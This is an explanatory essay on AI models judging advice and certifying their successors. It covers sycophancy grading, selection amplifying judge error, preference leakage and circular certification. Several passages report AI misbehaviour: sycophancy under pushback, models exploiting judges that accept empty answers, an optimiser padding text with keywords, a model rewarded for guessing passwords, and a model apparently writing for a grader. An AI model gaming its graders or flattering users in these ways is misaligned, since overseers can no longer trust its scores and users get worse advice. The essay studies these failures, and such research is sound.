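Trials may also be more useful for testing a feature of advice than a particular judge, because the result would remain useful after both the judge and the adviser had gone out of date. Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to give some participants specific, actionable advice and others more general advice. This made no detectable difference to whether people followed the advice or how they felt later. In the 20-model council described earlier, the judges' most common reason for preferring a reply was that it was more actionable. The trial is only weak evidence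 against that preference, because the instruction changed the advice very little. A trial with a stronger contrast could show whether judges are right to reward actionable advice.

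## What happens when a model's judgements train the next model?

When a developer trains a model on a judge's choices, whatever the judge overrates becomes more common in the next model's replies, and the same judge will then score that model higher. Such training can still improve advice, because judges also reward real merits. Anthropic's work on sycophancy in personal guidance is the case closest to advice. Most of the evidence on how errors spread comes from general prompts, mathematics, software and report writing, and none of it measures wisdom separately.

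### The training loop

The loop has four steps, shown here with the question of the woman whose brother wants a third loan:

1. The model in training writes several replies to her.
2. A judge compares the replies, or scores each one, following the developer's instructions.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes likelier to write replies like the preferred one and less likely to write replies like the others.
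4. After many such questions, a judge scores the new model's replies, and the developer decides whether to keep it.

The third step also changes how the model answers other questions. If the judge picks reply A, the five-step plan, the model may learn to suggest repayment schedules whenever money comes up, or to write in numbered steps whatever the subject. It is impossible to tell from a single verdict which feature of the reply led to it. Over thousands of verdicts, training strengthens whatever the preferred replies have in common.

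The best-known early version of this loop is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A model criticised and revised its own answers using a written list of principles. It then judged, in place of humans, which answer in a pair was less harmful. Anthropic called training on these judgements reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a case in which a model's judgements of advice were used to train the next model. A classifier searched a random sample of conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude grader then checked each one for sycophancy, judging whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved,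 and spoke frankly.

The grader found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations in total. It accounted for 12% of guidance conversations and, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones.

The researchers found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But more frequent pushback explains little of the extra sycophancy in relationship conversations. At those rates, six more points of pushback would add only about half a point of sycophancy (0.06 × 9 = 0.54), and the sycophancy rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall rate. Perhaps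 hearing only one side of a quarrel matters more, or pushback has a stronger effect when the subject is a partner.

Anthropic then built synthetic scenarios around the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well each reply followed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave.

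Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model received part of the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and less often across guidance as a whole.

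| Step | Who or what did it | Human check that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rating conversations for sycophancy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Staff revised the grader's instructions and checked a small subset of its ratings, using shared conversations |
| Choosing relationships as the target | Anthropic's researchers | The choice was human but relied on Claude's ratings |
| Writing the training replies | Claude | None |
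| Grading those replies | A separate instance of Claude | None |
| Grading the stress test | An automated grader | The same small check of shared conversations |

The measured rates depend heavily on the grader's accuracy because sycophancy was uncommon. Suppose, using invented error rates, that the grader catches 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the true rate were 5.3%, the measured rate would be 9%, and more than half of the grader's flags would be wrong. This is why a small manual check matters so much.

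The stress test may also overstate the new model's improvement, because Anthropic chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly. A new model that failed just as often, but in different conversations, would look better on this set. The comparison is good evidence that Opus 4.7 recovers better from those particular failures, but weaker evidence about how often it starts being sycophantic in an ordinary conversation. The news report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) also says that Anthropic's expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", and that its general sycophancy scores were very similar to those of earlier models.

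Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. It also can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards. The study measured sycophancy, which is only one way for advice to be unwise. For example, a reply that scolded the woman for being soft on her brother would easily pass a sycophancy check.

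### Grading guidance in later models

In the same study, Anthropic said it had begun to track broader qualities, such as honesty and respect for a user's autonomy, in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes how an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and a variant of it played users and set up difficult situations in about 4,100 test sessions. Mythos 5 then scored the new model's behaviour on several dozen qualities, including "admirable behavior", which Anthropic defines as wise or prosocial behaviour.

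A Claude model now scores a later Claude model on something close to wisdom. The definition also covers kindness, so a high score could reflect wisdom, kindness or both.

Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models. It often did better than Mythos 5 on admirable behaviour, support for autonomy and being good for the user, though Opus 5 did better still. It was also less warm than Mythos 5 and more of a "wet blanket", meaning too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Training against sycophancy could produce that combination, but the comparison doesn't show that it did.

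Anthropic regards these scores as useful mainly for comparing models. The scenarios are mostly handwritten edge cases, and the judge scores nearly every conversation on every quality, even when the conversation has little to do with that quality. The company says the prompts and detailed scenarios in its evaluations differ from those in training, except where it notes otherwise. Its staff also read hundreds of transcripts. These precautions make it less likely that a model has only learned to pass this test, but they don't remove tastes that Claude models share.

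Anthropic tests for one such bias, leniency towards Claude, by asking a model to grade examples of bad behaviour, sometimes naming Claude as the author and sometimes another model. Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when the prompt named Claude. The bias is small, but the test measures only the effect of the name, so it would not detect a preference for familiar wording.

### How selection magnifies error

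Suppose a judge's score for a reply is the sum of two parts:

score = wisdom + error

Both parts vary independently from reply to reply, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero, so the judge is neither lenient nor strict overall. The standard deviation of the scores is √(1 + 1) = 1.41.

Now the model writes 16 replies to the woman, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 points above the mean. Wisdom and error contribute equally to the scores, so each accounts for half of that gain. On average, the chosen reply is therefore 1.25 standard deviations wiser than the mean, and the judge overrates it by the same amount.

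| Replies to choose from | Gain in wisdom | Gain in error | Gain in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.55 |

Selection makes the advice wiser here. But the judge's error, which averages zero over all the replies, has a large average over the replies the developer keeps, so a developer who trusts the judge's scores will think the improvement is twice as large as it is.

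A second judge can expose this exaggeration. If its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, it will measure a gain of only 1.25 points. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the average Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models, it will measure a gain of 1.25 + 0.56 × 1.25 = 1.95 points, leaving much of the exaggeration undetected.

As a model improves, more of the gain in score can come from the judge's errors. In this example, the gain divides between wisdom and error in proportion to their variances. Earlier training might make the replies more alike in wisdom, reducing its standard deviation to 0.5, while the judge's errors vary as much as before. The reply the judge scores highest out of 16 would then be only 0.4 points wiser than average, and the judge would overrate it by 1.6 points.

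How much of a judge's error reaches the next model depends on the cause of the error. Random errors in the scores make training less efficient, but they don't consistently favour any flaw that the model could learn. If the judge overrates warmth or numbered steps, however, the winning replies will tend to have those features, and the next model will produce them more often. The judge then chooses among replies that are all warmer or more heavily formatted, and another round of training can make them more so.

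### Errors that training finds

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of replies is a poor guide to how safely it can train a model. In Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, models learned mathematics from judges that sometimes accepted empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Of two related judges, the more accurate was the one that models exploited more often. What predicted the first exploit was a product:

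exposure = how often the model writes a flawed answer × how often the judge accepts it

The flaw with the highest exposure came first in all 12 main training runs with exploitation, whereas the flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. Lyu and colleagues had taught the models these flaws beforehand, and models without that preparation exploited none of them, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

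If the same rule holds for advice, a developer should worry most about flaws that a model already shows often. Models often agree warmly with whoever is asking, so a judge that overrates such agreement even slightly would affect many training examples. A judge might also wrongly approve a reply that tells the woman to consult the stars, but models rarely write one.

A model can benefit from a judge's preferences without obviously cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a system's instructions to raise a judge's scores on software tasks. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser wrapped every explanation in stock phrases containing them. The scores rose although the explanations contained no more information. An optimiser working on advice might learn to add "I may be wrong" and "he may see it differently" to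 every response.

The researchers had also tuned the judge itself to match human labels. Its agreement with those labels was 80% on the small set used for tuning, but 51.9% on the full set. A developer who adjusts a wisdom rubric until it agrees with a few dozen human ratings could see a similar drop on a larger set.

Some errors arise because the judge lacks information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a system repeatedly revised its work in response to a judge that lacked the material the work had to be consistent with. The system's results got worse on two of three sets of documents and showed no clear change on the third. Using a more capable judge did not make up for the missing evidence. A judge of personal advice nearly always lacks evidence too, since it reads only one person's account of the situation.

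Checks before training can miss errors that a stronger model will find. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords, and the habit spread to other tasks. The company had tested those tasks with older, less capable models, which hadn't found some of the tricks. Around half of its computer-use tasks rewarded such behaviour or left room for it. These tasks didn't involve advice, but a judge that seems reliable when it grades older models' advice could likewise reward tricks that only a stronger model finds.

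Models may also learn to write for a grader. In one simulated conversation, a user came to depend heavily on an early version of Mythos 5.1 over many months. The model handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and pointing them towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a grader, but a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words described one passage as a "scoring-maximizing model-written response to an emotional support prompt". The tool's descriptions may be inaccurate. Still, a judge that reads only the conversation can't tell whether the model would give the same good advice if it did not expect a score.

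### Preference leakage

A judge can favour models that learned from text written by the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this bias in the title of their paper, *Preference Leakage*. It is much like same-family bias, but it can also affect models from different developers.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 general prompts. Copies of two unrelated "student" models, from Mistral and Qwen, were then trained on each set of answers. The three original models judged the students against one another.

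The leakage score measures how far the share of wins a judge gives its own student exceeds the average share that student gets from the two judges, as a percentage of that average. Suppose the GPT judge gives its student 60% of the wins and the Gemini judge gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. For Mistral students of GPT and Gemini, the average score on two sets of test questions was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good overall, a student would get about 62% of the wins from its own judge and about 38% from the other.

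Each judge is compared only with the other, so the score can't show which one is biased. The students of GPT and Llama had scores close to zero, and every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. Gemini may have strongly favoured its own student, or GPT and Llama may have had similar preferences.

Leakage varied with how the judge and the writer of the training data were related, and with how the student learned:

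| Condition | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge chose between the student's own answers | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to the loop that Anthropic described. The student wrote two answers to each prompt, the judge chose one, and the student learned from the choice instead of imitating the judge's writing. By the same conversion, a score of 5.2% means that about 53% of the student's wins came from its own judge and 47% from the other. So students picked up much less of a judge's taste from its verdicts than from copying its prose. But Li and colleagues tested only one round of training, and a developer may run many.

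The leakage increased with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and no amount was clearly safe. It was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and other subjective tasks. Advice is also subjective, although the study didn't test it separately.

The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, though a small classifier trained to do this identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a reply therefore doesn't protect against leakage. Much of the leakage seems to come from style and format. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

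Li and colleagues also tested several remedies on pairs of answers that people had already judged, with one answer in each pair from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often the GPT-4 judge was wrong in the student's favour than against it. Without any remedy, the gap was 17.8 points. Neither a warning in the prompt (18.3) nor paraphrasing the answers (18.7) reduced it, although paraphrasing had reduced the leakage score. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced the gap to 15.6. Measuring the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and correcting for it helped much more, reducing the gap to 7.3.

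These models are all old now, but the problem may be harder to avoid today. Developers seldom publish everything a model was trained on, so someone choosing a seemingly unrelated judge for a new adviser may not know which models' text or verdicts the adviser learned from.

### When the judge's scores stop tracking quality

A judge can stop being accurate once developers build systems around it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this problem circularity: an evaluator's output shapes a system, and evaluating that system then confirms the evaluator's own influence. This can happen by accident, through shared training data or similar methods.

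The computer scientists Laura Dietz and Charles Clarke tested this on search systems by using a judge's own relevance ratings to reorder the results. Human assessors found that the results improved, but the judge's ranking of the systems now matched the human ranking less well. The rank correlation for the top 60 systems, measured by Kendall's tau, fell from 0.89 to 0.63, and among the top ten it was only 0.38.

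In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested systems that write reports with citations. A Llama model judged each report by checking how many facts it covered from a human-written list and whether the cited documents supported its sentences. The researchers' own system used the judge's prompts to discard sentences that would fail. When they also gave the system the list of facts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

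The researchers don't regard those scores as real achievements. When they compared an ordinary report with one from the specially adapted system, they couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts, though one of them trusted the adapted report's citations more. In a later competition, a model judge gave several versions of their system between 0.97 and 0.99 for citations. Human scores for citations in a separate competition ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The gap suggests that near-perfect scores from a judge can hide differences people would notice, though it doesn't directly measure the judge's error because the tasks were different.

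In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, Dietz argues that most judging set-ups have this fault from the start. A developer tells a model to write helpful, balanced advice, then asks a model whether the advice is helpful and balanced. Because the judging prompt mirrors the writing prompt, the judge misses the same flaws as the writer and gives high scores. Dietz compares this to a fifth-grader marking their own paper and says no rubric or better-worded prompt can fix the problem.

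That goes further than the evidence. The search experiment produced real improvements, and judges often find faults in answers by the same model. But the argument applies to the loan question. If a model gives advice without asking what happened to the first two loans, a judge built from the same model may not notice the omission.

Dietz's remedy is to have people decide what a good answer must contain and to use the model only to check whether a reply contains it. For the loan question, a counsellor might require a reply to ask about the earlier loans and to consider both whether the woman can afford to lose the money and how a refusal would affect the relationship. A model could check thousands of replies against such requirements.

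*Insider Knowledge* shows that the lists must also stay out of training. A model that learned from them could mention all three points in every reply about money, even to a woman who has already explained that her brother repaid both loans. Dietz and colleagues recommend testing systems on criteria that their developers cannot see, and suggest hidden lists and judges that played no part in development as further safeguards. The developer of an advice model could likewise keep some questions, their lists and a set of human ratings away from both the model and the judge that trains it. The developer would need to collect new human ratings for each new model, because a judge that agreed with people before may not agree with them about replies from a model trained on its verdicts.

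## Can a judge of uncertain wisdom certify a wiser successor?

If a judge approves the model that will replace it, that is some reason to trust the successor. The reason is weak when nobody knows how good the judge is, and it gets weaker along a chain of models that each approve the next. Human ratings can strengthen it, but a judge no better than the model it rates can reduce the number of ratings a developer needs by at most half. The experiments below cover multiple-choice questions, finance, mathematics and the use of language, and none of them measured wisdom.

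### The argument from circularity

Suppose a developer wants to replace the model that advises the woman whose brother has asked for a third loan. The current model reads a thousand of the new model's replies to questions like hers and approves of them. A sceptic could object as follows:

1. A judge's approval supports trust in a successor only if the judge is reliable.
2. The only evidence that the judge is reliable is approval by similar judges.
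3. That approval counts only if the similar judges are reliable too, and the only evidence for that is more approval of the same kind.
4. So the developer has no support for the successor that doesn't already assume that such judges are reliable.

Most developers have some other evidence, but some come close to the sceptic's picture. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* checked its judge on 54 collections of code, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly measure how far one model agrees with another. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude graded Claude, although staff checked a small subset of the ratings.

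In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. Fifteen of the answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. A judge that used these answers to grade other models could have penalised correct responses.

### What is wrong with circular support

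In *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher Alston (1986) examined the same problem for eyesight and the other senses. One person believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and another looks and confirms it. Thousands of successes like this seem to show that the senses are reliable, but every check used the senses. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Alston called this epistemic circularity, because the argument doesn't have the reliability of the senses as a premise, yet nobody could accept its premises without relying on the senses.

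Alston did not conclude that the argument is worthless. Perhaps people are entitled to believe what they see unless they have a strong reason to doubt it. If so, they can be justified in believing that the goldfinch is there before anyone has shown that the senses are reliable, and they can use such beliefs as evidence. They could never do this if they first had to justify their trust in the senses.

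The sceptic's argument about judges depends on the same choice. If a judge only has to be reliable in fact, its approval can support a successor even if no one has shown that the judge is reliable. The sceptic's conclusion follows only if the developer must first have a reason to believe that the judge is reliable.

This does little to help a developer tell good judges from bad ones, because either kind can produce a record that looks good by its own standard. Alston conceded that a circular argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source. In later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he added that people could defend crystal-ball gazing in the same way, because if it is reliable, its own record can show that it is.

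Model judges are also in a worse position than the senses, because there are strong reasons to doubt them. Experiments show that many judges favour their own answers and are influenced by order, tone or formatting. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one plausible view is that circular arguments cannot remove a doubt once there is a reason for it. If tests suggest that a judge overrates warmth, its high scores for a warm successor do not remove the doubt about its judgment.

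The philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented a case that is closer to a model judge. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works, but she has no evidence that it does. In the version in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013), the gauge reads full on the first day, so she believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record and decides it is reliable, although she has never checked the tank. Vogel called this reasoning bootstrapping.

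Roxanne's gauge would have earned the same perfect record if it were broken. Titelbaum discusses the case in *Tell Me You Love Me* under the label "no-lose epistemology". A second judge's approval is slightly better evidence than Roxanne's record, because the second judge could have disagreed. How much its approval adds depends on how likely it was to disagree if the first judge was wrong. A closely related model trained on the first judge's verdicts would probably have agreed whether or not the first judge was right.

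Barnett argues that the mistake comes before anyone asks a source about itself. If Roxanne were entitled to believe on the first day that her tank was full, she could hardly avoid concluding that the gauge had read correctly, and after ten such days that it was reliable. But she had no reason to trust the gauge about fuel. If Barnett is right, barring a model from rating its own successor is not enough to make it a safe judge, because its verdicts on every other model are equally unverified.

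In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) argue against rejecting all bootstrapping and hold that fairly modest restrictions would be enough to meet Vogel's objection.

### What one approval is worth

The sceptic treats a judge as either reliable or not, but a developer can work with probabilities. Suppose a new model is as likely to be wise as unwise, and the judge passes 80% of wise models and 30% of unwise ones. Out of 100 wise and 100 unwise models, it would pass 80 and 30. By Bayes' rule:

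chance that an approved model is wise = 80 / (80 + 30) = 73%

Now suppose the developer is unsure about the judge. There is an even chance that it is discerning, with the pass rates above, and an even chance that it is lax and passes 90% of all models, wise or not. Averaging the two possibilities, it passes 85% of wise models and 60% of unwise ones:

chance that an approved model is wise = 85 / (85 + 60) = 59%

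Doubt about the judge has removed well over half of the gain, partly because an approval is also evidence that the judge is lax. A discerning judge would pass 55% of these models and a lax one 90%, so the approval lowers the chance that the judge is discerning from 50% to 55 / (55 + 90) = 38%.

A rejection gives the developer more information than an approval. It raises the chance that the judge is discerning to 82% and lowers the chance that the new model is wise by 23 points, from 50% to 27%. An approval changes the chance that the new model is wise by 9 points.

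If the judge has approved five models in a row, each as likely to be unwise as wise, there is only an 8% chance that it is discerning, though a long run of approvals may look like a good record, as Roxanne's did.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems either treat a judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough corrections. The paper's method accounts for the judge's rates of correct and mistaken passes when estimating a model's quality.

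### A chain of successors

An approved successor may become the next judge. Suppose that the first judge is certainly wise, that every wise judge has the discerning pass rates, and that every unwise judge is lax. Each new model has a 50% chance of being wise before the verdict. If w is the chance that the current judge is wise, then after an approval:

chance that the successor is wise = (0.9 − 0.1w) / (1.8 − 0.7w)

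The numerator is the rate at which the judge passes wise models, averaged over both kinds of judge. The denominator is that rate plus the corresponding rate for unwise models. With w = 1, the result is 73%, as before. The developer then uses 0.73 as the new w and repeats the calculation, using each result as the next w.

| Approved model | Chance that it is wise | Chance that it and all earlier successors are wise |
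|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | 73% |
| Second | 64% | 45% |
| Third | 62% | 27% |
| Fourth | 61% | 16% |

The chance that the newest model is wise falls until it levels off at about 61%, because the developer starts from 50% for each new model and the judge's approval adds a little. But the chance that every model in the chain is wise keeps falling.

The calculation assumes that, before the verdict, a new model's wisdom is independent of its judge's. This probably doesn't hold if the judge's choices also help to train the new model. Suppose that, before the verdict, a new model has a 70% chance of being wise if its judge is wise and a 30% chance if not. The first successor's chance of being wise rises to 86%, but the fourth's is 65%, and the chain settles at about 58%. The benefits of a wise first judge last longer, but so do the faults of any unwise model that is certified.

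The example also assumes that a wise adviser is a good judge and that the pass rates stay fixed as the models change. Both assumptions are doubtful.

### Could wisdom build on itself?

In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong suggests that a chain of successors could grow wiser through a "wisdom explosion", a process in which a system repeatedly makes itself wiser. Leong expects the system to combine people and AI models rather than be a single model. The main argument is that wisdom makes further wisdom easier to acquire, because a wiser system is better at telling whose advice is wise and which assumptions need questioning.

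In the example above, this would mean that wise judges become more discerning with each generation. Suppose the share of unwise models that they pass falls from 30% to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. The chances that the four successors are wise would be 73%, 68%, 70% and 73%. The chance recovers after the second generation, but the fourth successor is only as likely to be wise as the first. The remaining risk comes mostly from the chance that the judge is one of the lax ones, and making wise judges more discerning doesn't change that.

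Leong thinks the process needs a minimum level of wisdom to start, though perhaps not a high one. It may be enough not to be so ideological that one can't escape a bad set of ideas. The essay is a set of preliminary notes and doesn't test any of this. The sceptic's question also applies to the minimum level, since somebody has to judge whether the first system has reached it.

Leong explains why that is difficult in a companion essay, *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*. People disagree about what wisdom is, they can usually confirm it only across many situations over a long time, and they easily impose assumptions without noticing. Leong would rather train models to imitate particular people whom the developer considers wise. Checking whether a person would say something is easier than checking whether it is wise, because the developer can ask the person. If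 the person has died, the developer can hold back part of their writing and test the model against it.

This gives the developer a check independent of the models, but it tests only how well a model imitates a person, not whether that person is wise. Leong accepts that choosing the people is subjective, but replies that every method involves such a choice and that naming the people at least makes it visible.

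### When the successor is better than its judge

A judge that works well on ordinary models may underrate a wiser one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove an extreme version of this for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly. Model X gets the same 80 right and five more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the developer has no answer key and uses the judge's answers instead, X scores 95 and Y scores only 85, because X shares more of the judge's mistakes.

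- Model X matches the judge on the 80 questions and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95.
- Model Y matches the judge on the 80 questions and on the five that both get wrong, so it scores 85.

The better model loses because it disagrees with the judge on every additional question it gets right. The proof assumes that each candidate is right wherever the judge is right, which is only roughly true of real models. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of a general-knowledge test, to judge ten leading models. This changed the models' ranking a great deal but did not fully reverse it. A judge that would have offered a repayment plan could, in the same way, mark down a successor that asks about the first two loans.

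A developer can measure such bias against human verdicts on a random sample of the new model's replies and subtract it. The question is how many human verdicts the judge then saves. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Even if the judge rates an unlimited number of replies:

increase in the value of each human verdict ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this when every verdict is either right or wrong, and that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers. The multiplier is then at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, so the judge can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by at most half.

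An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose 90 of every 100 replies from the new model are good, and the judge classifies 85 of the 100 correctly. Even if it catches all ten bad replies, it must also reject 15 good ones, so 15 of its 25 rejections are mistakes. In this case ρ² is one third and the multiplier is 1.5. To estimate the share of good replies to within three percentage points, the developer would need about 384 human verdicts without the judge and 256 with it.

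In experiments on general-knowledge questions and comparisons between chatbots, the multiplier was often well below 2. It passed 2 only when the judge was stronger than the model it rated. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the multiplier slightly.

A judge that matches 85% of human verdicts can still overrate or underrate a model by up to 15 percentage points, and the bias can differ from model to model. In the worst case, the judge's uncorrected scores are sure to rank two models correctly only if the models differ by more than 30 points.

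The limit of 2 applies when judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it rates, the limit rises to 4. The result also depends on taking the human verdict as the truth. When counsellors disagree about whether a reply is wise, a judge that halves their work does not resolve the disagreement.

### Is good advice easier to recognise than to give?

Someone who would never have thought to ask about the first two loans may see why the question matters as soon as they read it in reply B. If models are like this, a judge could recognise advice wiser than its own.

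Krumdick and colleagues provide evidence against this for questions with definite answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, spending about an hour on each. Human annotators then marked 1,200 replies from six models to these questions and to a corrected set of MT-Bench questions. Model judges agreed closely with the human marks only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. When GPT-4o compared a right reply with a wrong one, using its own answer as a reference, its agreement with the human marks (kappa) was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it could not. It often failed to pick the right reply on the latter, although using its own wrong answer as the reference may have contributed to this.

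Giving the judge an expert's answer as a reference largely solved the problem. A small Qwen model with an expert's answer could judge better than GPT-4o without one. But a wrong reference was worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with the expert's answer and 0.21 with a version that people had edited to be wrong.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared how well 14 models use language appropriately with how well they judge whether someone else has. One of the three tasks used questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" A good reply points out that there is no king. In the other two, models chose between words such as "a" and "the", or completed a logical deduction.

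Many models were better at judging answers than at producing them, especially when the question contained a false assumption. But on those questions the prompt told the judge what the false assumption was, whereas the answering model had to notice it unaided. That comparison also covered only three models, because only those had human labels.

Together, the two studies suggest that models judge well when told what to look for, and much less well when they have to work it out themselves. The loan question contains a similar trap if the woman asks only how to draw up the agreement, which assumes that she should lend the money. A judge has an easier task if its rubric requires replies to question this assumption than if it has to spot the assumption itself. But a person had to spot it first to write the rubric, so the wisdom in the verdict comes partly from that person.

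Sieker and Zarrieß also found that judging an item correctly did not reliably predict answering it correctly. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that judges advice well also gives wise advice. The reverse assumption is just as risky, and a developer makes it in a chain of successors when promoting each model to judge because it gives good advice.

### Do human raters face the same regress?

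A defender of model judges can ask who certifies human judges. The psychiatrists who disagreed about a chatbot's proper boundaries could each have found colleagues to support their view. If every source of evidence needs a second source to show it is reliable, the second needs a third, and eventually the sources run out or repeat. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most philosophers would rather accept some circular support than conclude that nobody knows anything.

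Circularity alone is not a reason to prefer people to models. Dorner and colleagues note that their result applies to any biased rater, including poorly instructed crowd workers. If most of the crowd workers are wrong more often than the model they rate, their labels are worth little compared with accurate ones.

But this reply lowers confidence in human raters without giving a reason to trust the models more. A developer can also learn more from adding a human judge than from adding another related model, because people and models make partly different mistakes.

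People also help set the standard for wise advice. How much the loan is worth risking depends on what the woman values, so her own considered view partly determines whether the advice is wise for her. A thermometer can replace a person's guess about the temperature because the temperature doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. The wisdom of advice does depend on that, which limits how far any judge could take over from the people the advice concerns.

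### Small steps with outside checks

The most practical reply to the sceptic is that a developer can certify a series of models, each slightly wiser than its judge, rather than a much wiser model all at once. People can check each step.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested part of this idea on difficult mathematics problems. They trained judges on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, then tested the judges on answers from stronger, mostly newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. They used three base models and three training methods. All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

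Judges trained on the stronger models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on such answers than judges trained on the older models' answers. Updating an old judge with newer answers also worked, and for two of the three base models it did about as well as training a new judge from scratch. So a judge can keep up with better models, but this training relied on knowing which answers were correct, which Singh and colleagues knew because their problems came with solutions. With advice, people would have to identify the correct answers for each generation of models.

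In the Bayesian example, even a little independent evidence about the judge is valuable. Suppose counsellors have established that an older model is unwise, and the developer shows the judge that model's replies without revealing this. A discerning judge would reject the model 70% of the time and a lax one 10% of the time. If the judge rejects it, the chance that the judge is discerning rises from 50% to 70 / (70 + 10) = 88%. If the judge then approves the new model, the chance that the new model is wise is 68% instead of 59%. If each new judge in the chain has to pass this test before it rates a successor, the chance that the newest model is wise stays at about 71% instead of falling to 61%.

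The test is effective because the evidence comes from people and the judge can fail it. It would lose its value if the unwise model's replies were so obviously bad that even a lax judge could recognise them, or if they had appeared in the judge's training data. Singh and colleagues' judges did up to 10.2 points worse on new questions than on questions from their training, so a judge's success on familiar cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

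Small steps can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose each successor's advice is good two percentage points less often than its predecessor's, and the human check can detect only a difference of five points or more. A developer who compares each model only with the one before will never notice the decline, although the fifth successor is ten points worse than the original. A developer who compares every model with the original would detect it by the third successor, when the difference reaches six points. This comparison requires keeping the original model's replies and having the same people, or people trained to the same standard, rate them alongside the new ones.
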